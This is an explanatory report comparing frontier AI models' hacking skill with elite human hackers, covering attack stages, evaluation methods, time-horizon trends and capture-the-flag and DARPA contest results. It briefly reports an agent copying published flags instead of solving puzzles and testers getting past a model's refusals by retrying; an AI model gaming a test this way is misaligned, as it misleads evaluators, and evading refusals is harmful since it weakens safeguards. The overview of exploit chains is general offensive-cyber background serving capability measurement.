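# Frontier AI hacking skill compared with elite human hackers

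## What hackers do and how their skill can be measured

Hacking, in the sense of breaking into computer systems, means getting a program, device or network to do something its design forbids. Criminals do it for money, and intelligence services do it for secrets. A sizeable legal industry does it with the owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weak points before someone else finds them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are newer to hacking and have improved quickly. In late 2023 the best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gathers two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one task that normally requires ten years of experience, and the models of 2026 are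 considerably more capable. Whether they match the best human hackers depends on which part of hacking is being compared and which humans they are compared with.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a spy wants the design files of a manufacturing company. The spy first learns what an outsider can about which software the company runs, who works there, and which machines can be reached from the internet. The spy then needs to find a vulnerability in that software. A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design forbids, and a program of millions of lines contains many. Hackers look for them by reading the source code or, if the maker keeps it secret, by working backwards from the compiled program, which is called reverse engineering. They also use fuzzing, feeding a program masses of altered inputs and watching for crashes.

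A flaw's value depends on who knows about it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. An N-day is one that has already been disclosed or patched. Attackers can still exploit it on systems where the owner has not installed the patch, and the patch reveals a lot about where the mistake was.

Once the spy knows of a flaw, they still have to write an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the spy's own code. Suppose the flaw is in a web browser, and an employee opens a page that the spy controls. Modern browsers have mitigations, protections that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. One common mitigation shuffles the layout of the program's memory, so an exploit can't rely on anything being in its usual place, and the spy may need a second flaw to learn the layout.

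If the exploit works, the spy controls one part of the browser, but that part runs inside a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised program from controlling the rest of the machine. To get out, the spy needs another exploit, against either the sandbox or the kernel, the core of the operating system. Even then, the spy often has only an ordinary user's rights and must gain an administrator's, perhaps by exploiting yet another flaw. A sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of defence is called an exploit chain, and the attack fails if any one of them fails. This is why researchers talk so much about hardened targets, which are current, fully patched systems with their production mitigations switched on. A flaw that is trivial to exploit in a bare test program may be nearly useless against a hardened target.

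The spy now has a foothold, a first point of access inside the network, but the design files are on another machine. To reach them, the spy usually relies more on passwords and careless settings than on new flaws, collecting credentials on one computer, trying them on the next, and repeating. Meanwhile, the company's monitoring software records logins and unfamiliar programs, and any security staff may be reading the alerts. Copying the files and setting off an alarm an hour later is a worse result for the spy than reading the company's mail unnoticed for a year.

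Many real intrusions need no zero-day, because a stolen password or an unpatched server gives the attacker a foothold. A person can therefore be very good at breaking into networks without ever practising how to find new flaws, and the usual lists of attack stages reflect this. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement (going from machine to machine) and the objective, typically control of the whole domain. It has no separate stage for discovering a new flaw or escaping a sandbox.

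MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a more detailed catalogue. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to split attacks into steps in nine risk models, then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the harm. Looking at separate steps matters because a low chance of success at one step limits the whole attack. If a team has a 95% chance at each of five independent steps and a 10% chance at a sixth, it completes all six 7.7% of the time. Perfect performance on the five easy steps would raise that only to 10%. A model that outperforms every human at most steps could therefore still succeed less often than a person who is good at the hardest one.

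### Which humans?

The people whom other hackers regard as elite fall into several groups, and these overlap less than an outsider might expect.

Contest players are the most visible group of elite hackers. Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which teams break into prepared systems to retrieve secret strings called flags. The best-known CTF takes place each summer at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Teams from many countries play a qualifying round, and a small number reach the final. The final has mostly used an attack-and-defence format, in which every team runs the same flawed programs and has to patch its own copies while breaking into the other teams' copies. Finalists are very quick at taking apart a program they have never seen. But the organisers put the flaws there, so players know that a solution exists, which is a valuable advantage over hackers attacking real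 targets.

Pwn2Own contestants bring zero-day exploits for current, patched products such as browsers and phones, whose flaws were not planted for the contest. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, buys vulnerabilities and passes them on to the makers. Contestants win money if an exploit works within a few tries and a short time limit. The demonstration takes minutes, after weeks or months of preparation. People who can do this to a browser or a kernel often spend years on a single product. The list of winners leaves out many of them, who never enter a contest because they work for the makers, for research teams such as Google's Project Zero, or for firms that sell exploits to governments.

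Bounty hunters work under looser rules and choose their own targets, very often websites and online services. A bug bounty is a programme in which an organisation rewards outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid, so speed and breadth matter a lot. Platforms such as HackerOne rank hunters by the reports that organisations accept, and a hunter can rank highly with a few deep findings or many modest ones.

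A penetration test is an authorised attack on a client's systems, meant to find weaknesses. The client sets the scope and the dates, so the tester can't switch to an easier target. Red teams carry out a version of this test in which they imitate a real attacker and try to get past the client's defenders. People in the trade interviewed for *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, research for Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), gave data privacy, cost and the security of public models as reasons for not adopting AI widely. The ministry concluded that red teams would keep relying on specialised manual work until the tools matured. Most testers are competent professionals who would not call themselves elite, and they seem to be the nearest match for the "human expert" in most AI evaluations.

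The skill of the leading state operators is measured differently, by whether the target ever finds out. Their organisations can assign different specialists to finding flaws, building tools and carrying out the intrusion, and can buy what they can't make. They also have time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a patient attacker can wait for favourable conditions, scout, and recover and learn from failed attempts in ways that a hurried one cannot. No scoreboard exists for this group, and the public knows mainly about the operations that were detected.

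Beating one group of hackers is weak evidence of being able to beat another, because each score leaves out skills that the others depend on. A team could win at DEF CON even if its members had only ever found flaws that were planted for them. A browser researcher may never have moved through a company network, and an intelligence service would have no use for a contest champion who can't avoid detection. People's skills do carry over to some extent. Many exploit researchers learned through CTFs, so a high contest rank is decent evidence that a person could learn the other skills. That inference is much weaker for a language model, which has been trained on text about all of these activities and may be good at one and poor at a closely related one for reasons that don't apply to people.

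### What a fair comparison has to fix

Readers of headlines most easily miss how much access the attacker has at the start. AISI runs some of its tests in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks from start to finish. In its older ranges, the attacker begins already inside the network. Other tests provide the source code or a running copy of the target. XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking, tested how much each of these helped Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the developer Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The model did worse without the live system than without the source code, even on benchmarks where the flaw lay purely in the code, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

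AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that in July 2026 the institute's ranges still had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an attacker who sets off alerts scores the same as one who avoids them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that AI may be strengthening defenders as well, which a test of attack alone misses.

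The designer of a test with planted flaws knows the answer and believes the problem can be solved. Anyone searching for unplanted flaws has to decide where to look and when to give up. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved its latest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, although the range had no deliberately planted route. That made it harder in this respect than earlier ranges, but other conditions were easier than in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the lack of a security team and a setup error that gave the newer model a head start.

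Tools can change a score as much as a better model can. A model runs inside an agent framework, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI spent two weeks improving the framework for one leading model and gained nearly 10 percentage points on its development tasks. The improved version also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised framework used (tokens are the chunks of text in which developers measure and bill a model's work). Some contest entrants are whole cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help. A language model may be only one part of such a system, alongside fuzzers and other analysis programs, so a win doesn't measure the model's skill alone. For a comparison with humans to be meaningful, the humans need a debugger and a fuzzer too.

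Time and money are awkward measures for comparing models with people, because a model, unlike a person, can run as many copies at once. AISI put the cost of a long run by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85 on one range, a simulated company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The cost of a success also depends on how often runs succeed, and neither model had finished the range by the time Mythos Preview became the first to do so. If an $85 run did succeed 30% of the time, a success would cost an average of 85/0.3, or about $283, plus the cost of telling successes from failures.

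Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, and they also add filters. A test with these safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test with them on measures what a customer can get it to do. The results can differ greatly or be nearly the same. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

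The last condition is whether the answer was already in the training data. Models learn from internet text that includes write-ups of old contest puzzles, advisories on known flaws and sometimes the exploits themselves. When a test reuses that material, a model may recall a solution instead of working one out, which researchers call contamination. Human hackers read the write-ups too, and a lot of everyday attacking consists of applying known tricks, so recall isn't quite cheating. But a score on published answers doesn't show how the model would do on a flaw that nobody has described. The best remedy is to test on material that appeared after the training data ended or that never became public. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of exploit-building and 39% on the part with flaws from June to August 2026. Contamination needn't account for the whole drop,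 because recent flaws may also be harder.

Published standards tend to fix some of these conditions and leave the rest open. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts the near future of AI, defines an AI's "hacking horizon" as the length of task it solves half the time, measured by how long the task takes a top professional team of five. The AI gets ten submissions with feedback and must cost no more than the humans. However, the benchmark behind the forecasts consists of CTF puzzles. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, puts a model at the Critical level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. That definition specifies the targets but sets no time limit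 or budget and doesn't compare the model with any human group.

### One success in ten tries

The same model can accurately be given a mediocre score or an excellent one, depending on how many attempts it is allowed. If a model succeeds in 30% of its runs, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success in ten runs is about 97%.

Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program can make a thousand attempts in private and keep the one that works, provided a success is easy to recognise, so the 97% chance of success within ten tries is the right figure. On a live network, failures leave traces. If one in five failed attempts alerts the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success within ten tries drops to about 68%. If half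 of failed attempts alert them, it drops to 46%.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which they often aren't. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering without source code, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to noze. If each attempt at each task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four. Evidently, it could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The later GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. With three more attempts, Astra solved about 93% of the tasks it had first failed, while Sol solved only 29%. This difference is arguably more informative than the gap between their first-attempt scores.

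The published time for a contest puzzle is often that of the first team to solve it, so it is the best result out of many teams, some of which have several people working in parallel. Comparing a model's average run with that record understates the model's relative skill, while comparing the best of its ten runs with one tester's only week of work overstates it.

### Turning success rates into hours

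Success rates on a fixed set of tasks stop being informative once the tasks are too easy, so several groups now measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method and first applied it to software work.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's version, which uses a suite of self-contained tasks that each require the model to find and exploit a weakness. AISI assigns each task the time it would take a cyber expert. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and AISI uses its success rates to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's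 Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

METR converts success rates to hours by fitting an S-shaped curve. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)), where a and b are chosen to fit the results. Near the middle of the curve, each doubling of t lowers the chance by a similar amount, and b sets how steep the drop is. The 50% horizon is the t at which a equals b·log₂ t. The 80% horizon is 1.39/b doublings lower, because ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. If b is 0.6, for example, that is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Horizons at different thresholds are therefore not comparable, though news stories sometimes compare them.

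AISI plots the horizons of the leading models against time and fits an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in one year and 8 in two, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9 in one year and 34 in two.

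The institute has not given a single reason for the revision. The change of success threshold does not explain it, since the institute had found a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80%. The most important factor is probably the period each curve covers. The curve that AISI published in December 2025 ran from early 2023, when models managed tasks of less than ten minutes, to mid-2025, when they managed more than an hour. The institute called its 8-month doubling time an upper bound. The 4.7-month curve begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, so it leaves out the earlier, slower years that the December curve averages with the faster ones.

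Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models alongside ten security professionals, found the same pattern, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Its estimated doubling time was 9.8 months measured from 2019 but 5.7 months measured from 2024. The acceleration therefore looks real, though the exact rate depends on the starting date. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software.

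Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then broke away from both curves. The suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers lifted the limit. For scale, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or some 26 months at the faster pace. Mythos Preview appeared roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its day, so this exaggerates the jump somewhat.)

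No one knows how far above the trend the two models stood, because a curve can't locate the point where success drops to 80% if success hardly drops. The institute gives them very wide error bars, and says that without the token limit it could not calculate horizons at all. It left open whether they were an isolated leap or the start of a faster trend, and it does not seem to have published a new doubling time since. Public tests also became too easy. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

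The human data are weaker than the model data. Few of AISI's experts attempted the six longest tasks, which now determine the result, and different experts might have been faster or slower. The time a person needs is also a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

Estimates of a model's time horizon can differ widely depending on how it is measured. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) revisits an independent study from June 2025, which used five benchmarks and put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes. AISI's figure for about the same date, at the same threshold, was over an hour. Peters gave each model only one attempt at each task and names the human time estimates as another weakness. If human times come from contest records, which count only the fastest team,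 tasks look shorter than they are for most people, and the models' horizons come out shorter too. Even so, Peters's estimate of the doubling time, about 5 months, is close to other estimates.

That agreement makes sense, because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time doesn't change. Only an error that grows with the length of the task changes the doubling time. For example, if the experts' estimates are right for 15-minute tasks but double the true time for eight-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, five apparent doublings are really four, and a doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 5.9 months.

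The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how models' horizons would change if they were measured against elite hackers instead of AISI's experts. If DEF CON finalists worked four times as fast as those experts on every task, each model's horizon would be a quarter as long. Models would need two doublings to make up the difference, which would take a little over nine months at the 4.7-month pace. This conversion works only for tasks that both groups can finish. Much of what sets a browser-exploit researcher apart is work that an ordinary expert would never finish, and AISI's scale cannot include such tasks.

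## Capture-the-flag contests against human teams

A machine first played against the best human teams in August 2016, years before language models could hack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where seven cyber reasoning systems attacked one another for more than eight hours without human help. The systems used fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would make the program misbehave. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, and the organisers of DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest invited it to play in that weekend's final. Mike Walker, who managed the DARPA programme, said in the agency's announcement that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

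Mayhem, the best machine of 2016, finished last of the 15 teams, although the game suited it in one respect: the DEF CON organisers had built it on the same simplified operating system as DARPA's tournament. Mayhem played by invitation and never had to qualify, so the result doesn't show how far it was below the weakest finalist.

### What a flag proves

Mayhem won one attack-defence game and lost another. Debono (2026) explains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that attack-defence games run in short rounds called ticks, and that in each tick a team scores for the flags it steals from other teams and for keeping its own services running. A team also loses points if its patch stops an attack but breaks the service.

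Most of the contests that language models have entered use the jeopardy format. The organisers post separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, websites, reverse engineering and the exploitation of compiled programs. Each puzzle hides one flag, and a team earns points by submitting it. Many organisers lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it, so a handful of very hard puzzles usually decides who wins. Teams have no systems to defend, and they can return to an unsolved puzzle later in the contest.

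A flag is attractive evidence because anyone can check it instantly. *A New Order for a New Era*, published by Order of the Overflow, the organisers of the 2018 DEF CON final, includes a sample flag of 48 letters and digits that nobody could guess. A team that submits such a string has almost certainly reached the place where the organisers hid it, though the string doesn't show how. In jeopardy contests the flag is often a readable phrase, and one entrant in a 2025 contest had to instruct a model to stop guessing plausible phrases.

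The flag for an old puzzle may be on the internet. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a study, CTFusion, in which an agent's score on a public set of past puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1% when researchers gave it web search. The logs contained 71 attempts to use public material about the puzzles, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag outright. The same researchers entered agents in five live contests with unpublished puzzles, where the average score was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the old ones. Live contests are therefore much better evidence than puzzle archives, even though their conditions are messier.

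Capturing a flag, even honestly, involves only part of the work of real hacking. The security firm Include Security compares the two in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). A puzzle has one target and a planned solution, while a penetration tester has to search a huge system for flaws. Puzzle programs are usually small enough to read in full, but real code can run to millions of lines, some of which the tester can't obtain or run. The tester also has to decide whether a finding is really a flaw. For example, a page that anyone can open without logging in may look like a serious mistake when the client meant it to be public. A tester who goes outside the agreed scope may also damage someone else's system, whereas a contestant who breaks the rules risks disqualification.

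### Fast starts in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025, and its results depended heavily on the contest's difficulty. At PicoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the year's hardest contests. According to Anthropic, about 70% of PlaidCTF teams also solved nothing, so either a beginner or a decent amateur could have scored zero there.

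Airbnb's invitation-only contest in June was for teams of up to five from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place. Over the next two days it solved two more and fell to 39th of about 180 teams. Human teams kept solving challenges on the second day that they had been stuck on during the first, which Claude mostly couldn't do.

Two of the seven competitions tested defence. Student teams protected a network against a human red team, and Claude finished 10th of 28 and later 6th of 9, with some allowances that the students didn't get. It never logged in to one server, which showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text. The animation filled Claude's working memory, the system summarised that memory for a fresh copy of Claude, and the copy had no record of the login attempt. Anthropic competed again in 2026, with up to 32 agents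 against teams of eight students, and finished 7th of 11, as The New York Times reported in *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, held two contests to see what other people could get out of the same models. It ran them with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, and offered prize money for the best AI entries at the first. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results. The first contest had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, all of which entrants could solve on their own computers. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own older agent would solve about half. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The best of them, a system named CAI, came 20th. Anthropic's entry, which its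 researcher started 32 minutes late, came 30th.

CAI's 20th place put it in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The second figure is more useful because teams that solved nothing tell us little about human skill. The best human teams were about as fast as the AI entries, and some of their members attributed this to years of professional play and familiarity with the standard tricks.

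AI agents did much worse in the second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, which was broader. About two thirds of its 62 challenges required interacting with a remote machine. CAI solved 20 and came 859th of 8,129 teams, which put it in roughly the top fifth of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two. Their agent frameworks had not been designed for remote machines, so these low scores reflect the frameworks more than the models.

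From these results, Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% time horizon of about one hour, measured by how long the median participant took. Against the fastest 1% of human teams, the figure was 1.3 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* (2025). One possible reason that the better teams, perhaps surprisingly, give the longer horizon is that timing starts when a participant first downloads the files, and strong teams often open every challenge at once and return to some of them hours later.

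The contest tested only a small sample of AI systems. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell offensive AI, but none took part. CAI, which placed 20th, came from a start-up that volunteered, and its developers had spent about 500 hours on it. Another entrant placed 33rd after spending only 17 hours adapting existing tools.

### NeuroGrid and its 3.2

Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison in November 2025 with NeuroGrid, a 72-hour jeopardy contest with 36 challenges across nine domains and four difficulty levels. Its analysis, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, covered the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but their advantage shrank steadily among better teams.

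| Teams compared | AI solve rate as a multiple of human | AI speed as a multiple of human |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges defeated every AI team.

Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by dividing the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human teams that did, then averaging these ratios across challenges. This stops the popular, easy challenges from dominating, but it also gives a challenge that hardly anyone solved as much weight as one that hundreds solved. Suppose 5 of the 120 AI teams and 20 of the 958 human teams solve a hard challenge. The ratio is 2.0, and it rises to 2.4 if one more AI team solves it.

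A large part of the advantage comes from who took part. Of the teams that tried a challenge, 46% of the human teams solved at least one, compared with about 73% of the AI teams. Leaving out the teams without a solve multiplies every ratio by (441/958)/(87/120), or about 0.63, which reduces 3.2 to 2.0. Even 2.0 may overstate the AI teams' advantage, because people who connect an agent to a contest platform are probably keener than the average registrant, and perhaps more skilled.

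Comparing only the top 5% is fairer because it removes most of the casual players, but the sample is small. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared six AI teams with 48 human ones. Some of NeuroGrid's "human-only" teams may also have used AI, which would make the AI teams' measured advantage too small. At a San Francisco contest in 2025, Include Security's tester saw almost half the players with ChatGPT open.

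A more basic problem is that the AI teams included people. Their agents connected to the platform through a standard interface for linking models to outside tools, and human supervisors could redirect an agent that got stuck. The 1.69 therefore compares strong players who had agents with strong players who didn't, and doesn't measure how models perform on their own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that one entry, CAI, solved 15 challenges in the first hour and took the lead among the AI teams for good in the sixth.

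Among teams that solved a given challenge, Hack The Box found that AI teams were 43% faster than human teams. Help Net Security reported in *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* that they were slightly slower on average, which contradicts the original report and is probably a mistake. But the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often followed their agents into unproductive loops, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The fourfold speed-up in the top tier therefore seems to depend on having a person who can tell when an agent is wasting time.

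The AI advantage was 2.40 on very easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. On average, only 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human teams solved a given very easy challenge. By domain, the advantage ranged from 5.15 in secure coding to 1.68 in forensics, with AI security and blockchain near the top and coding (2.09) and reverse engineering (2.17) near the bottom. Hack The Box attributes the pattern to creativity, saying that agents dominate structured work but the best humans nearly match them on tasks that require improvisation. Forensics doesn't fit that explanation very well, because the AI teams had their smallest advantage there even though much of the work is patiently sifting through files and logs. The 36 challenges covered nine domains, or about four each, so one or two unusual puzzles could produce most of the differences between domains.

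### The contests of 2026

The change was clearest at BSidesSF, an annual contest in San Francisco with easy to medium puzzles. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 of the 688 teams solved all 52 challenges, and Include Security reports that the top ten had automated the whole process. Agents solved most puzzles within minutes of release, including some exploitation puzzles that almost certainly no team would have solved a year earlier. The winners, Veria Labs, ran several models in parallel on each puzzle, with another model passing useful discoveries between them. Speed broke the tie, so more agents and faster computers helped more than a cleverer player.

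AI agents were common among the top teams in Hack The Box's *2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark*, a contest for company teams. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. That share is a minimum for AI's contribution, since players can ask a chatbot for help and submit the flag themselves. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024, though Hack The Box changed the challenges between years. The human win in the article's headline took place at NeuroGrid, and the 2026 benchmark had no such contest between humans and machines.

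Codegate, a large international contest in Seoul, let an AI compete as a separate entrant. The Korean university KAIST and the contest's organisers built an agent and invited it to the July 2026 final, for which 20 teams from eight countries had qualified. The agent stood 7th at one point on the first day, according to Kim (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*, and finished 18th. Claude had similarly fallen in the rankings at Airbnb's contest a year earlier. But the teams above the agent at Codegate also used AI. Yoo (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes the winning result largely to combining several AI models. Codegate therefore showed that one autonomous agent was weaker than most teams of excellent players with AI models of their own.

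The best controlled figures for models without human partners come from AISI's suite of CTF-style tasks. On the hardest tier, labelled expert, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, each with error bars of eight or nine points, so the gap is far too small to rank them. Both models could solve most puzzles of a kind that no model could solve two years earlier. The scores don't establish where either would finish in a contest, because the winner is usually the team that solves the remaining third.

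OpenAI's later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have done well on a different kind of test. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a result from Zero Energy, a simulated network on which no human teams competed. Models now solve nearly all of the older puzzles. Shapira reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles, at the first attempt and 97.0% within ten attempts. The hardest of these puzzles once took a human team almost 25 hours. But Cybench's puzzles are public, and leaked answers affected some earlier scores.

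DEF CON remained the hardest public test. At the 2025 final, teams solved two challenges with major help from language models, which were of little use on the others. As late as April 2026, Include Security still judged that AI could not solve most challenges at that level by itself. The 2026 qualifier, held in late May, combined the usual jeopardy format, described in *DEF CON Quals 2026* (CloudLabs UFSCar, 2026), with some head-to-head events. It drew 686 teams, up from 195 the year before, according to *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선* (Kim, 2026). This increase is not good evidence that AI drew more teams, because Carnegie Mellon University put the 2025 field at more than 2,300, so the two sources evidently count teams differently.

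Twelve teams played the final in August. BlueWater, a multinational alliance, won, and 0x4b52, a team of about 30 Koreans, came second. Some of the strongest players no longer competed. The chief executive of Theori, a Korean security firm whose players had been on the winning side four years running, had retired from the contest, and other Theori players had joined the organisers. It is hard to say what AI contributed to the result. The Korean AI company Wrtn had offered a Korean finalist its models for analysing vulnerabilities, and no rule separated a team's own work from its models' work. People were still on the winning teams, but the ranking doesn't show whether they would have beaten a team of agents, because no autonomous entrant like Mayhem competed.

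### Bans, separate divisions and new games

Contest organisers had noticed the problem months earlier. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie, who helped run that year's RITSEC contest, recalls the qualifier for another contest, DiceCTF, as a breaking point after which players felt they could not place well without letting models do some of the solving. RITSEC banned language models. UMassCTF created an "Old Fashioned" division for people who wanted to play without autonomous agents, partly because beginners learn little when agents solve the easy puzzles.

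LakeCTF, a contest run by students at the Swiss university EPFL, went furthest, banning AI tools of every kind, from agents to code completion. Its organisers considered allowing only free models but expected those to become good enough to solve the puzzles too. In *The no-LLM policy*, LakeCTF's explanation of the ban, they admit that they won't enforce it, since players at home can always run a model on their own machines, but the ban was strict at the final, where ten teams competed in person at EPFL. Organisers elsewhere have tried to detect or block AI traffic to the contest servers, and Apvrille and Cauquil conclude in *Chain of Thought F\*\*\*s everybody* that every remedy so far has its limits.

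Other organisers made AI agents a subject of their contests. The student contest iCTF added puzzles about them in March 2026, according to ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), and finalists in a Korean government contest had to build agents that solve security problems. OtterSec, the security firm where Debono works, stopped sponsoring most jeopardy contests and offered $100,000 for formats in which human decisions still matter. Debono's own attempt was a shooting game in which teams reverse-engineered the software, wrote cheats and bots, and played them against one another, so a solution could be better or worse than a rival's, not just right or wrong. Attack-defence contests have some of the same advantage, but Debono warns that they reward large teams and prepared tools, and that AI can speed up that preparation too.

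*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which studied 41 contestants, found that they handed larger and larger parts of the work to AI as the contest went on.

Include Security's tester, playing alone, came 5th at BSidesSF in 2025 and would have come about 75th in 2026 without a model. Nothing suggests that the tester had become worse at hacking. An open scoreboard from 2026 reflects human skill, models and spending together, so readers can't isolate the human skill. Older scoreboards are much closer to a record of unaided skill, but most of their puzzles are no longer good tests of a new model, because it may have seen them or their solutions in training. A clean comparison needs new puzzles and an in-person contest where someone watches the players' screens.

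## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used unpublished flaws and had no human players. Teams built cyber reasoning systems that had to find vulnerabilities in open-source software, prove that they existed and patch them. Unlike the machines in DARPA's 2016 tournament, these systems got the source code of programs that people use, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

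Forty-two teams entered, and seven got through the semifinal in August 2024. In the final, their systems ran for about 143 hours, and the rules forbade human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the teams' code. Several of these researchers were on the winning team, and others had helped to run the contest.

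The final had 53 challenges, 48 of them scored, drawn from 24 projects written in C or Java. The smallest had 16,000 lines of code, and Wireshark had 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, writing most of them by hand so that no language model could have seen them in training. In 16 of the scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system received a set of recent changes and had to work out whether they had introduced a flaw.

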